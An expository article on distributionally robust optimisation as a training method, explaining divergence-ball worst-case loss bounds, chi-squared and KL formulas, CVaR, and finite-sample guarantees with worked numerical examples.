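# Distributionally robust optimisation as a training regulariser: loss guarantees over divergence balls around the training distribution

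## Average loss, shifted data and divergence balls

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for training statistical models, from simple regressions to language models. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, whereas DRO picks the model with the lowest loss under the worst change in the data, up to a size the modeller sets beforehand. In one widely used version, the allowed distributions form a ball, which contains every distribution within a set divergence (a kind of distance) of the one that produced the training examples. This gives an upper limit on the model's expected loss that holds for every distribution in the ball.

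### What an average can hide

A loss is a number for how badly a model does on one example, such as the squared error of a forecast. Write $\ell(\theta;X)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $X$, and $P$ for the training distribution, from which the training examples come. A modeller would like to minimise the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;X)]$ but has only a sample $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore minimises the sample average

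$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;X_i).$$

With enough examples, this average comes close to the expected loss on $P$. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) cites bounds on the difference between the two to justify the method.

The average loss can stay the same, though, while a model gets much worse on a small group. If the group makes up 10% of the data, a 0.1 cut in everyone else's loss offsets a 0.9 rise in the group's. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, simulated a case of this. They drew 2,000 examples with five input variables and gave one variable a different effect on the outcome in the 5% of cases where its value was highest. Those cases have little effect on the average, so ordinary training mostly fits the other 95%. With robust training, the 90th-percentile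 loss fell and the average loss rose slightly as they allowed larger changes in the data. As a real example, they cite speech recognition, which is less accurate for people with minority accents.

A classifier can do badly even on classes that are not rare in the training data. Namkoong's lecture slides *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) plot an image classifier's accuracy on each class of CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of images in 100 classes. Every class had the same number of training examples and average accuracy was around 60 to 70%, yet the classifier did badly on certain classes.

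Data also change after training. A company may train a driving system in California and then deploy it elsewhere. Duchi and Namkoong note that models lose accuracy even on new test sets built by the same procedure as the old ones. If examples from the new setting are available, a modeller can reweight the training data towards them, an approach known as domain adaptation. DRO is for cases where nobody knows the new setting in advance.

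### Measuring a shift

Suppose that later examples come from a distribution $Q$ instead of $P$. The density ratio $L(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ is how many times more likely an example $x$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. Its average under $P$ is 1, and it turns the loss on $Q$ into a reweighted loss on $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)]=\mathbb{E}_P[L(X)\,\ell(\theta;X)].$$

An f-divergence condenses the whole ratio into one number. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and average it:

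$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(L(X))].$$

If $Q=P$, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Convexity ensures that no other $Q$ has a negative divergence. The choice $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy, and $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives the total variation distance. The chi-squared divergence, which leads to the simplest formulas, is

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L(X)-1)^2\big].$$

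Take the group with 10% of the data and let it rise to 50%, with no change in the make-up of the group or of the rest. The density ratio is $0.5/0.1=5$ inside the group and $0.5/0.9\approx0.556$ outside it, so

$$D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12\big[0.1\,(5-1)^2+0.9\,(0.556-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,[1.6+0.178]=0.889.$$

Nearly all of the total comes from the group, because squaring amplifies large ratios. More generally, changing a group's share from $a$ to $b$ gives a divergence of $(b-a)^2/(2a(1-a))$. The value depends on the direction of the change, and a fall from 50% to 10% gives only 0.32. It also depends on $f$. The original shift has a KL divergence of 0.511 and a total variation distance of 0.4, so a radius means little unless the divergence is specified.

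Definitions of the chi-squared divergence differ by a factor of two. Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of one half. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, leave it out, so under their definition the same shift has a divergence of 1.778. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, require $f''(1)=2$, which for this divergence also drops the half. The half arises naturally in the Cressie-Read family, a single formula that yields the KL and chi-squared divergences as special cases. Omitting it lets a statistician read a radius directly from a table of the chi-squared distribution. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, quote results in both conventions on a single page. Anyone who copies a radius from one paper into the formula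 of another should first check that the conventions match. Radii below include the half except where the text gives both values.

### The ball and its guarantee

The divergence ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with $D(Q\|P)\le\rho$. A model's worst-case loss is its highest expected loss over that ball:

$$\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;P)=\sup\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)]: D(Q\|P)\le\rho\}.$$

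At radius 0 the ball contains only $P$, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary expected loss. As the radius grows, the worst-case loss can rise but never fall. DRO chooses the $\theta$ that minimises the worst-case loss.

If a model has a loss of 1.0 on every example in the 10% group and 0.1 on every other example, its expected loss on $P$ is 0.19. When the group makes up half of the data, the expected loss is 0.55. This is also the worst case over the chi-squared ball of radius 0.889, because raising the group's share above half would exceed that radius. If losses vary within the group and 1.0 is only their mean, the worst case is higher than 0.55, since some distribution in the ball puts extra weight on the group's highest-loss examples. Nobody has to identify the group beforehand, because the ball also includes distributions in which any other tenth of the data makes up half.

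The guarantee fits on one line:

$$\text{if } D(Q\|P)\le\rho,\ \text{ then }\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)]\le\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;P).$$

Duchi and Namkoong introduce the inequality with the word "evidently", and it does hold by definition, because the highest value over a set is at least as high as the value at any member of the set. It needs no assumption about the data or the model, and it also holds for a model trained in the ordinary way. DRO's contribution is to select the model for which the bound on the right-hand side is lowest.

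So we can conclude very little from the inequality alone. A limit of 0.55 may be too high to be useful. The modeller can also only estimate it, with some error, because $P$ is known only through a sample. And the distribution of the later data may lie outside the ball. If $Q$ gives positive probability to examples that have none under $P$, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and no ball of finite radius contains $Q$.

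The robust model is also not guaranteed to beat the ordinary one on a particular $Q$. The guarantee puts an upper limit on the robust model's loss but does not compare it with the ordinary model's, and Duchi and Namkoong say that it does not ensure any improvement over ordinary training for shifts other than the worst. In another of their simulations, they trained classifiers on 100 examples, where each label had a 90% chance of matching the side of a plane on which its example fell, and then rotated the plane in the test data by up to 180 degrees. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation, but the ranking reversed as the rotation grew, until the most robust model had the lowest.

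That experiment used a radius of 0.5 for three choices of $f$, including chi-squared. A rotation by $s$ degrees reverses the usual label for a fraction $s/180$ of examples and has a chi-squared divergence of about $3.56\times s/180$, so the chi-squared ball around $P$ contains only rotations of up to about 25 degrees. For larger rotations, the robust models' good results are an experimental finding that no guarantee covers.

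### A fixed radius and a shrinking one

In practice the ball is centred on the empirical distribution $\widehat{P}_n$, which gives each of the $n$ training examples probability $1/n$. A chi-squared ball around $\widehat{P}_n$ contains only reweightings of those $n$ examples. The meaning of the worst-case loss over this ball depends on how the radius changes as $n$ grows. Duchi and Namkoong distinguish two aims that use the same procedure except for the choice of radius.

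A shrinking radius, $\rho/n$, suits a modeller who still cares about the loss on $P$ itself, because the risk that the sample misrepresents $P$ also shrinks as the sample grows. Duchi and colleagues proved that, for any one model chosen beforehand, the range of expected losses over such a ball is a confidence interval for the true expected loss. In large samples, the interval contains the true loss with the modeller's chosen probability if $\rho$ is the matching quantile of the chi-squared distribution. For 95%, that value is 3.84 in their convention and 1.92 if the divergence is defined with a factor of one half. With 1,000 examples, a tenth of them from the group in the running example, the 95% ball lets the group's share rise to 11.9%, which is the upper end of the usual margin of sampling error on a share of 10%. With 100,000 examples, it lets the share rise to 10.2%.

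A fixed radius suits a modeller who expects later data to differ from $P$ by an amount that more sampling from $P$ will not reduce. At radius 0.889, the group's share can rise to half of the data whether the sample has a thousand examples or a million. The worst-case loss therefore does not converge to the average loss on $P$ as the sample grows, because it must still account for the expected shift.

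Lowering average loss on $P$ and protecting against shifted data are easily confused, because both methods give more weight to examples with high loss and both are called distributional robustness. The theory in Duchi and Namkoong's 2016 paper concerns loss on $P$, and it uses a ball with a shrinking radius as a workable substitute for a penalty on the variance of the loss. In the paper's classification experiments, the robust models did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. This resembles protection against a shift towards the rare classes, but once $n$ is large the ball allows hardly any change in the mix of classes, so the gain carries no guarantee for a population in which those classes are common. Namkoong's doctoral thesis, *Reliable machine learning via distributional robustness* (2019), separates the two aims, with one part on small perturbations as a way to get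 better estimates and the next on even performance across subpopulations.

### Where the idea came from

The two aims also have different origins. Kuhn and colleagues trace worst-case reasoning over distributions to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The set of distributions with a given mean and variance is loose, because very different distributions can share both.

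Control engineers and economists used balls in the KL divergence (relative entropy) to describe errors in a model. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, designed controllers for the worst noise distribution within a relative-entropy limit of a nominal one. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, analysed a decision maker who fears that the data come from a perturbed version of an approximating model, with the perturbation also limited by its relative entropy. Collecting more data does not correct a wrong model, so this work is closer to the fixed-radius approach.

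The shrinking radius comes from statistics. In 2013, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues showed in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* that regions defined by f-divergences, such as chi-squared and KL, arise naturally as confidence sets for unknown probabilities. They worked with distributions over finitely many outcomes and had problems such as inventory control and finance in mind.

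Duchi, Namkoong and colleagues at Stanford began working on this problem in 2016, at first with the radius $\rho/n$. Duchi and colleagues extended the confidence statements to general distributions, and Duchi and Namkoong turned the ball into a training method with finite-sample guarantees. Namkoong and Duchi gave an algorithm that takes about as much computation as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for minimising average loss. In their 2018 paper, Duchi and Namkoong held the radius fixed and studied subpopulations and shifted data. In 2020 Levy, Carmon and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gave algorithms for convex losses over chi-squared balls. The number of gradient evaluations these algorithms need does not depend on the size of the training set or the number of parameters.

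## How a chi-squared ball bounds the loss

The guarantee bounds a model's expected loss on every distribution in the ball. This bound is the largest expected loss over infinitely many distributions, but computing it for a chi-squared ball doesn't require searching through them. The mean and variance of the loss on the training distribution give an upper limit on it, and a slightly longer formula gives its exact value.

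### The change in expected loss is a covariance

Fix a model and write $\ell$ for its loss, $\mu$ for the mean of that loss under $P$ and $\sigma^2$ for its variance. Reweighting by the density ratio $L$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mu=\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)\,\ell].$$

The density ratio averages 1 under $P$, so $L-1$ averages 0, and subtracting the constant $\mu$ from the loss changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mu=\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)(\ell-\mu)]=\mathrm{Cov}_P(L,\ell).$$

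So the expected loss changes by exactly the covariance of density ratio and loss. It rises only if the shift makes high-loss examples more common at the expense of low-loss ones. If the density ratio is uncorrelated with the loss, the expected loss does not change, however far $Q$ is from $P$.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $L$ under $P$ is $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)}$, by the definition of the divergence, and inside the ball this is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$. Therefore

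$$\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;P)\le\mu+\sqrt{2\rho\,\sigma^2}.$$

In the running example (a loss of 1.0 on a tenth of the data and 0.1 on the rest), the mean loss is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.27. At radius 0.889 the multiplier $\sqrt{2\rho}$ is 1.333, so the bound is $0.19+1.333\times0.27=0.55$. This matches the loss found earlier by raising the high-loss group's share to one half.

At radius 0.5 the expected loss can rise by at most one standard deviation, and at radius 2 by at most two. The same bound holds for the mean of any other quantity, because the derivation used no property specific to losses. Kuhn and colleagues prove a converse. For any bounded function of the data, consider the squared difference between its means under $P$ and $Q$, divided by its variance under $P$. The largest value of this ratio over all such functions is the chi-squared divergence, or twice the divergence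 if it is defined with the factor of one half. No smaller measure of distance would therefore make the bound true for every loss. They also prove the bound for unbounded losses with a finite mean, although it gives no information if the variance is infinite.

### When the bound is exact

Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when one variable is a multiple of the other. The bound is therefore exact if the ball contains a distribution whose density ratio rises in a straight line with the loss:

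$$L^*(x)=1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell(x)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

This function averages 1 and has exactly the divergence $\rho$. However, it can turn negative for examples with very low loss, which would give them negative probabilities. It stays non-negative as long as the lowest loss is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$ below the mean. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) give the same condition for a sample. In the running example, the condition holds up to radius 4.5, where the high-loss group makes up all of the data and the worst-case loss is 1.0.

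With more than two loss values, the condition can fail at a much smaller radius. Suppose 20% of examples have a loss of 0, 70% a loss of 1 and 10% a loss of 3. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.6, so the straight line gives nonnegative density ratios only up to radius 0.3. At radius 1 it would give the zero-loss examples a density ratio of $-0.83$. The bound of 2.095 still holds, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. The worst distribution in the ball gives the zero-loss examples no weight and has an expected loss of 2.033.

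That gap is small, but the difference between the bound and the exact value matters for training. Variance increases with unusually low losses as well as unusually high ones. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on every example, and an improvement reduces the loss to 0 on 1% of them. At radius 1, the mean plus $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations rises from 1 to 1.13, so minimising that formula would favour the original model. The exact worst-case loss stays at 1 because some distribution in the ball leaves out the improved examples. In general, the exact value can never rise when a loss falls, because it is a maximum over averages with non-negative weights.

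### A threshold on the loss

A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz handles the low losses properly. Pick any number $\eta$ and write $(z)_+$ for $z$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)]\le\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}.$$

The first inequality drops negative terms, and the second is Cauchy-Schwarz. Since $\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)$, which is at most $1+2\rho$ inside the ball, every choice of $\eta$ gives a valid upper limit. Lemma 1 of Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper establishes that the best choice gives the worst-case loss exactly:

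$$\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;P)=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\right\}.$$

The derivation starts from a more general dual formula, which has one variable for the limit on the divergence and another for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the first leaves only the second, $\eta$. The result replaces a maximum over distributions with a minimum over a single number, and all its averages are taken under $P$.

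The best $\eta$ is a threshold on the loss. Levy and colleagues give a general expression for the worst distribution. For a chi-squared ball, it makes the density ratio proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+$, so examples with losses below $\eta$ get no weight and the rest are weighted in proportion to how far their losses exceed it. When $\eta$ is below every loss, the worst-case loss is exactly $\mu+\sqrt{2\rho\sigma^2}$, with $\eta=\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$. The threshold rises with the radius, and this formula stops being exact once the threshold passes the lowest loss.

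In the example with three loss values, the threshold at radius 1 is 0.69. The density ratio is 0 for the zero-loss examples, 0.69 for those with a loss of 1 and 5.16 for those with a loss of 3, so the last group grows from 10% of the data to 52%. What replaces the simple formula is a version of it for the examples above the threshold. If they make up a share $a$ of $P$, and their losses have mean $m$ and variance $v$, then

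$$\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;P)=m+\sqrt{\big(a(1+2\rho)-1\big)\,v},$$

until the worst case reaches the highest loss and can rise no further. Here $a=0.8$, $m=1.25$ and $v=0.4375$, which gives 2.033. The multiplier is smaller than before (1.4 under the root instead of 2) because removing the zero-loss examples has already used up part of the radius.

Some methods subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the divergence from the expected loss instead of limiting the divergence. Levy and colleagues show that the objective is then $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, with the variance in place of the standard deviation, provided that $\lambda$ is at least the mean loss minus the lowest loss. With a smaller $\lambda$, low-loss examples get zero weight here too, and the objective depends instead on the mean and variance of the losses above a threshold.

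Duchi and Namkoong conclude from the dual formula that protecting against shift is equivalent to controlling the tail of the loss. The right-hand side contains no $Q$, and a modeller can lower it only by reducing losses above the threshold. Two models whose losses have the same distribution under $P$ have the same worst-case loss at every radius, even if their high losses fall on different inputs. The method therefore does not need a description of the expected shift and cannot use one.

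"Tail" is a loose term here. At small radii the threshold lies below all the losses, so the "tail" is the whole distribution and every example keeps some weight.

### Error rates and rare events

Classification error is a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a classifier errs with probability $p$ under $P$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With only two loss values the simple formula is exact until the error reaches 100%, so the worst-case error is

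$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

For a classifier with 5% error, the worst-case error is 14.7% at radius 0.1 and 35.8% at radius 1. It reaches 100% at radius 9.5, where the ball first includes the distribution containing only misclassified examples, which has a density ratio of 20 on the errors and 0 elsewhere. The worst-case error is 100% whenever $p$ is at least $1/(1+2\rho)$, so at radius 1 the guarantee is worthless for any classifier that errs on at least a third of its training distribution.

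Because of the square root, the worst-case error falls more slowly than the ordinary error. Cutting the ordinary error fivefold, from 5% to 1%, reduces the worst-case error at radius 1 only from 35.8% to 15.1%. For small $p$, halving the worst-case error requires cutting the ordinary error to roughly a quarter.

A failure with a probability of one in a million under $P$ can reach a probability of about 0.14% at radius 1, which makes it some 1,400 times as likely. It is still rare, and making it certain would take a radius of about 500,000. But if an application needs the probability to stay at or below one in a million after any shift within radius 1, the probability under $P$ would have to be about one in two trillion or less, which is far too low for ordinary testing to confirm.

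### Other divergences and the moments they need

How far a rare event can rise depends on how heavily the divergence charges for large density ratios. The Cressie-Read family varies this with one parameter $k$:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

Chi-squared is the case $k=2$, and KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1. For $k>1$ the dual formula keeps its shape. Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy-Schwarz to other powers, replaces it in the argument for the upper limit, and the result is

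$$\inf_\eta\left\{\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\right\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

The worst-case loss is finite if the loss has a finite moment of order $k_*$. A small $k$ penalises large ratios only lightly, so the ball is bigger and the loss must have a finite moment of higher order. The table gives the consequences at radius 1 for the two examples above.

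| Divergence | Moment of the loss | 5% error can reach | One-in-a-million event can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ($k\to1$) | exponential | 55.6% | 9.5% |
| $k=1.5$ | third | 44.4% | 0.83% |
| Chi-squared ($k=2$) | second | 35.8% | 0.14% |
| $k=4$ | order 4/3 | 19.9% | 0.006% |

The columns differ mostly in how they treat rare events. For a common event such as a 5% error, switching between KL and chi-squared changes the worst case by a factor of about 1.6, but for the one-in-a-million event it changes it by a factor of nearly 70. At small radii, all members of the family give nearly the same worst case. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses and any $f$ that is smooth near 1, the worst-case loss at small radii is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, up to a remainder that vanishes faster as the radius shrinks. With the scaling used here, that multiple is $\sqrt{2\rho}$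 for the whole family. At radius 0.01, for example, a 5% error can reach 8.1% under chi-squared and 8.4% under KL.

The last column also shows why KL balls need exponential moments. Under KL, the highest probability a rare event can reach falls only with the logarithm of its original probability, so even a one-in-a-billion event can rise to 5.9% at radius 1. Suppose a loss exceeds each large value $t$ with probability $t^{-4}$, so that its variance is finite. A chi-squared ball can raise that probability to about $\sqrt{2\rho}\,t^{-2}$, and the event's contribution to the expected loss, $t$ times this probability, shrinks as $t$ grows. A KL ball can raise the probability to roughly $\rho/(4\log t)$. The product with $t$ then grows without limit, so the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius. If the probability of exceeding $t$ falls exponentially instead, the size of its logarithm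 grows in proportion to $t$ and the product stays bounded.

The exact KL formula has the same requirement built in. It follows from a classical identity of Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues review:

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\right\}.$$

The expectation must be finite for at least one $\lambda$. This always holds for bounded losses such as classification error, but can fail for losses such as squared error or log loss on data with extreme values. For bounded losses, the argument against a KL ball is instead that much of its worst case may depend on events so rare that the training data contain no examples of them. Duchi and Namkoong leave the right choice of $f$ and $\rho$ as an open question.

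### The worst subpopulation

At the other end of the family is a hard cap on the density ratio. Let $k$ grow, and let the radius grow with it so that the factor in front of the dual formula stays at $1/\alpha$. (At a fixed radius that factor would shrink to 1 and leave only the mean.) In the limit, the set contains every $Q$ whose density ratio is at most $1/\alpha$, and the worst-case loss is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance:

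$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\inf_\eta\left\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]+\eta\right\}.$$

Here $k_*$ is 1, so the loss only needs a finite mean. The worst distribution gives the maximum weight $1/\alpha$ to the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses and no weight to the others, so CVaR is the average loss on that fraction. With 1,000 training examples and $\alpha=0.1$, it is the mean of the 100 highest losses. Levy and colleagues point out that on a sample of $n$ examples, any $\alpha$ of $1/n$ or less gives the single highest loss. The cap allows a smaller increase in the probability of rare events than any row of the table, since with $\alpha=0.1$ a one-in-a-million event can become at most ten times as likely.

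The density ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is at most $1/\alpha$ exactly when $P$ is a mixture in which $Q$ has a share of at least $\alpha$. An upper bound on $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss of every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the data, whether or not anyone has labelled it. The worst tenth is rarely a group that a person would name, because it consists of the examples with the highest losses wherever they occur, including losses due to noise or wrong labels. The average loss of an actual group of that size is therefore usually lower.

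Duchi and Namkoong describe the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball as a mixture of CVaRs, chosen to be as bad as possible, so the ball does not correspond to one subpopulation size. In the example with three loss values, the worst density ratio was 0, 0.69 and 5.16. This is the sum of two layers, a ratio of 0.69 over the top 80% of losses and a ratio of 4.47 over the top 10%. The layers carry probabilities of 0.553 and 0.447, and the mean losses over them are 1.25 and 3, so the mixture gives $0.553\times1.25+0.447\times3$, which is again 2.033. The ball thus protects both a large, mildly worse part of the data and a small, much worse one. The radius determines which share it protects in full.

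The effect on a trained model is easiest to see when estimating a mean. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's examples, the data come from several populations with different centres and the same normally distributed noise, and the loss is the squared distance from the estimate. With $\alpha=1$, minimising CVaR gives the overall mean. As $\alpha$ falls towards 0, the estimate approaches the point whose greatest distance from any centre is smallest. If 90% of the data centre on 0 and 10% on 1, it moves from 0.1 towards 0.5. A modeller with group labels would choose the same point to minimise the highest group loss, but this method doesn't use labels. Duchi and Namkoong call the example stylised, and the result depends on the equal noise. If one population were much noisier than the others, most of the highest losses would come from it even if the estimate were exactly at its centre.

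### An average, not a single input

All these limits apply to the average loss under $Q$, so the guarantee that Duchi and Namkoong call "uniform performance" does not ensure a low loss on every input. A classifier with a worst-case error of 14.7% can still misclassify that share of inputs under some $Q$ in the ball, and the guarantee does not identify which inputs those are.

A limit on the average loss restricts how often high losses occur. If losses are never negative and the worst-case loss is 0.55, then under any $Q$ in the ball at most 55% of examples can have a loss of 1 or more, and at most 5.5% a loss of 10 or more. But it does not limit how high the loss on any one example can be. If an input has probability zero under $P$, as every single point does when the data are continuous, its loss can take any value without changing the worst-case loss at any radius.

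This matters most when somebody chooses the inputs deliberately. A person who finds one failing input and submits it repeatedly creates a distribution that lies entirely on that input. If the input has probability $p$ under $P$, the ball contains this distribution only if its radius is at least $(1-p)/(2p)$. Classical robust optimisation addresses this case by minimising the highest loss over a set of individual inputs. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to a 1973 paper by Soyster and note that it can be too conservative for practical use, because it treats every input in the set alike, however improbable.

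## Estimating the worst-case loss from a sample

The formulas so far use means and variances from the training distribution $P$, but a modeller can only compute $\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;\widehat{P}_n)$, the worst-case loss over a ball around the sample. With a fixed radius, the guarantee depends on how close this estimate is to $\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;P)$.

### What the ball around the sample leaves out

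A continuous $P$ gives the $n$ sampled examples a total probability of zero, so it is not a reweighting of them, and its chi-squared divergence from the sample is infinite. Zeng and Lam (2021) point out in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an f-divergence ball around the sample therefore never contains a continuous $P$. Divergences with a finite maximum, such as total variation, don't solve the problem, because every continuous distribution is at the maximum distance of 1 from the sample, and a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution.

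The same is true of a continuous $Q$. In the running example, the shift that raises the high-loss group from 10% to half of the data has a divergence of 0.889 from $P$ but an infinite divergence from any sample. Distributions in the ball around the sample can only approximate this shift by giving more weight to the sampled members of the group. A model that has memorised the training set has zero loss on every training example, so its worst-case loss over the ball is zero at every radius, even if it fails on most new examples.

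The ball can contain $P$ if there are only finitely many possible outcomes. For that case, Zeng and Lam prove a bound on average loss under $P$, using a radius of roughly $m/n$ for $m$ outcomes and $n$ examples. However, their proof needs a very large sample, which comes to ten trillion examples for ten equally likely outcomes and a 10% chance that the bound fails.

For continuous data, Zeng and Lam suggest centring the ball on a smooth estimate of $P$, such as a kernel density estimate, which spreads each example's probability over nearby points. The ball then contains continuous distributions, but any error in the smooth estimate adds to the error of the bound. They leave explicit bounds for this case to later work and expect convergence to slow, much as it does for balls in the Wasserstein distance (the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another).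 A Wasserstein ball around a sample can contain a continuous $P$, but the radius needed shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions.

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, change the divergence instead of the centre. They combine the KL divergence with the Wasserstein or Lévy-Prokhorov distance, so that moving the examples slightly no longer makes the divergence infinite. With the plain KL ball, they found a counterexample in which the worst-case loss fails to bound the true loss of all decisions at once, even though the loss function is continuous. The smoothed ball gives such a bound for any $P$ on a bounded region, with a probability of failure that decreases exponentially with the sample size. Because the bound is on the loss under $P$, it corrects the over-optimism that comes from choosing and judging a decision on the same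 sample, but it doesn't protect against a later shift.

### Comparing two worst-case losses

Duchi and Namkoong keep the ordinary ball around the sample and treat its worst-case loss as an estimate of the worst-case loss around $P$. The ball around $P$ does contain continuous distributions. If the estimate is off by at most $s$, every $Q$ within $\rho$ of $P$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)]\le\mathcal{R}_\rho(\theta;\widehat{P}_n)+s.$$

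Their Theorem 2 gives a value for this slack. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and some $M\ge1$, and that the modeller fixed the model before drawing the sample. For the Cressie-Read divergence with parameter $k>1$, write $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$ for the factor in front of the dual formula. Then, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$, the two worst-case losses differ by at most

$$s=10\,n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}\,c^2M\,\max\!\Big(\frac{c}{c-1},2\Big)\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2\log n}\Big),\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

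The proof first shows that the worst-case loss on a sample is rarely far from its average over all possible samples, and then that this average is close to the worst-case loss on $P$. The average never exceeds the worst-case loss on $P$, so a sample tends to understate it. This is because the dual formula chooses the threshold $\eta$ to minimise the value for each sample separately, and the average of these minima is at most the minimum for $P$.

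For the chi-squared ball with $\rho=1$, $M=1$ and a 10% chance of failure, the slack is 3.6 at 10,000 examples. The bound is uninformative at that size because no loss can exceed 1. The slack first falls below 1 at about 164,000 examples, and it is 0.43 at a million and 0.048 at a hundred million. For a classifier with a 5% error on a million examples, the estimated worst-case error is 35.8%, and the theorem guarantees only that the true value is below 79%.

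Most of this slack comes from the constants in the proof. A classifier's worst-case error depends only on its ordinary error and rises with it, so an upper confidence limit on the ordinary error also gives one on the worst-case error. If a fixed classifier gets 500 of 10,000 test examples wrong, the 95% upper limit on its error is about 5.4%, which gives a worst-case error of about 37%. The slack is between one and two percentage points, whereas Theorem 2 gives 3.6 for the same number of examples. The theorem covers every bounded loss and every $k>1$, and is more useful for showing how fast the estimation error shrinks than for computing a limit.

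### When the data also choose the model

Training breaks the assumption that the model was fixed in advance, because it picks a model with low losses on the sample. A bound for a trained model therefore has to hold for every model that training could have picked. With a finite list of models, one can add up the probabilities that the bound fails for each one. For an infinite class, Duchi and Namkoong multiply the failure probability for a single model by a covering number, the smallest number of models needed so that every model in the class has nearly the same loss as one of them on every input.

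If the loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to the number of parameters $d$. The worst-case loss of a robustly trained model then exceeds the lowest in its class by at most a bound like the one above, with 60 in place of 10 and $2d\log(2n)$ in place of $2\log n$. Suppose the losses are scaled so that the remaining constant, which also multiplies the bound, is 1. With a million examples and radius 1, the bound is 7.5 for a model with ten parameters and about 2,300 for a model with a million parameters, a small number for a neural network. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their lower bounds do not match this dependence on dimension and leave sharper measures of complexity as an open problem.

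Language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. This loss has no upper limit, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it. A modeller could stop the model from giving any answer a probability below one in a million, which caps the loss at 13.8. But the cap also multiplies the slack, which rises from 0.43 to 5.9 at a million examples, even for a model fixed in advance. Duchi and Namkoong leave unbounded losses with thin tails to later work.

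A more recent approach replaces the covering number with a measure of what the algorithm actually learned. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, imagine $n$ pairs of examples, with a coin flip deciding which of each pair goes into the training set and which into a validation set. Let $I$ be the information that the trained model's predictions on all $2n$ examples give about the coin flips. For the chi-squared ball of radius 1, the expected gap between worst-case loss on the validation set and on the training set is at most

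$$2\sqrt3\,\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}.$$

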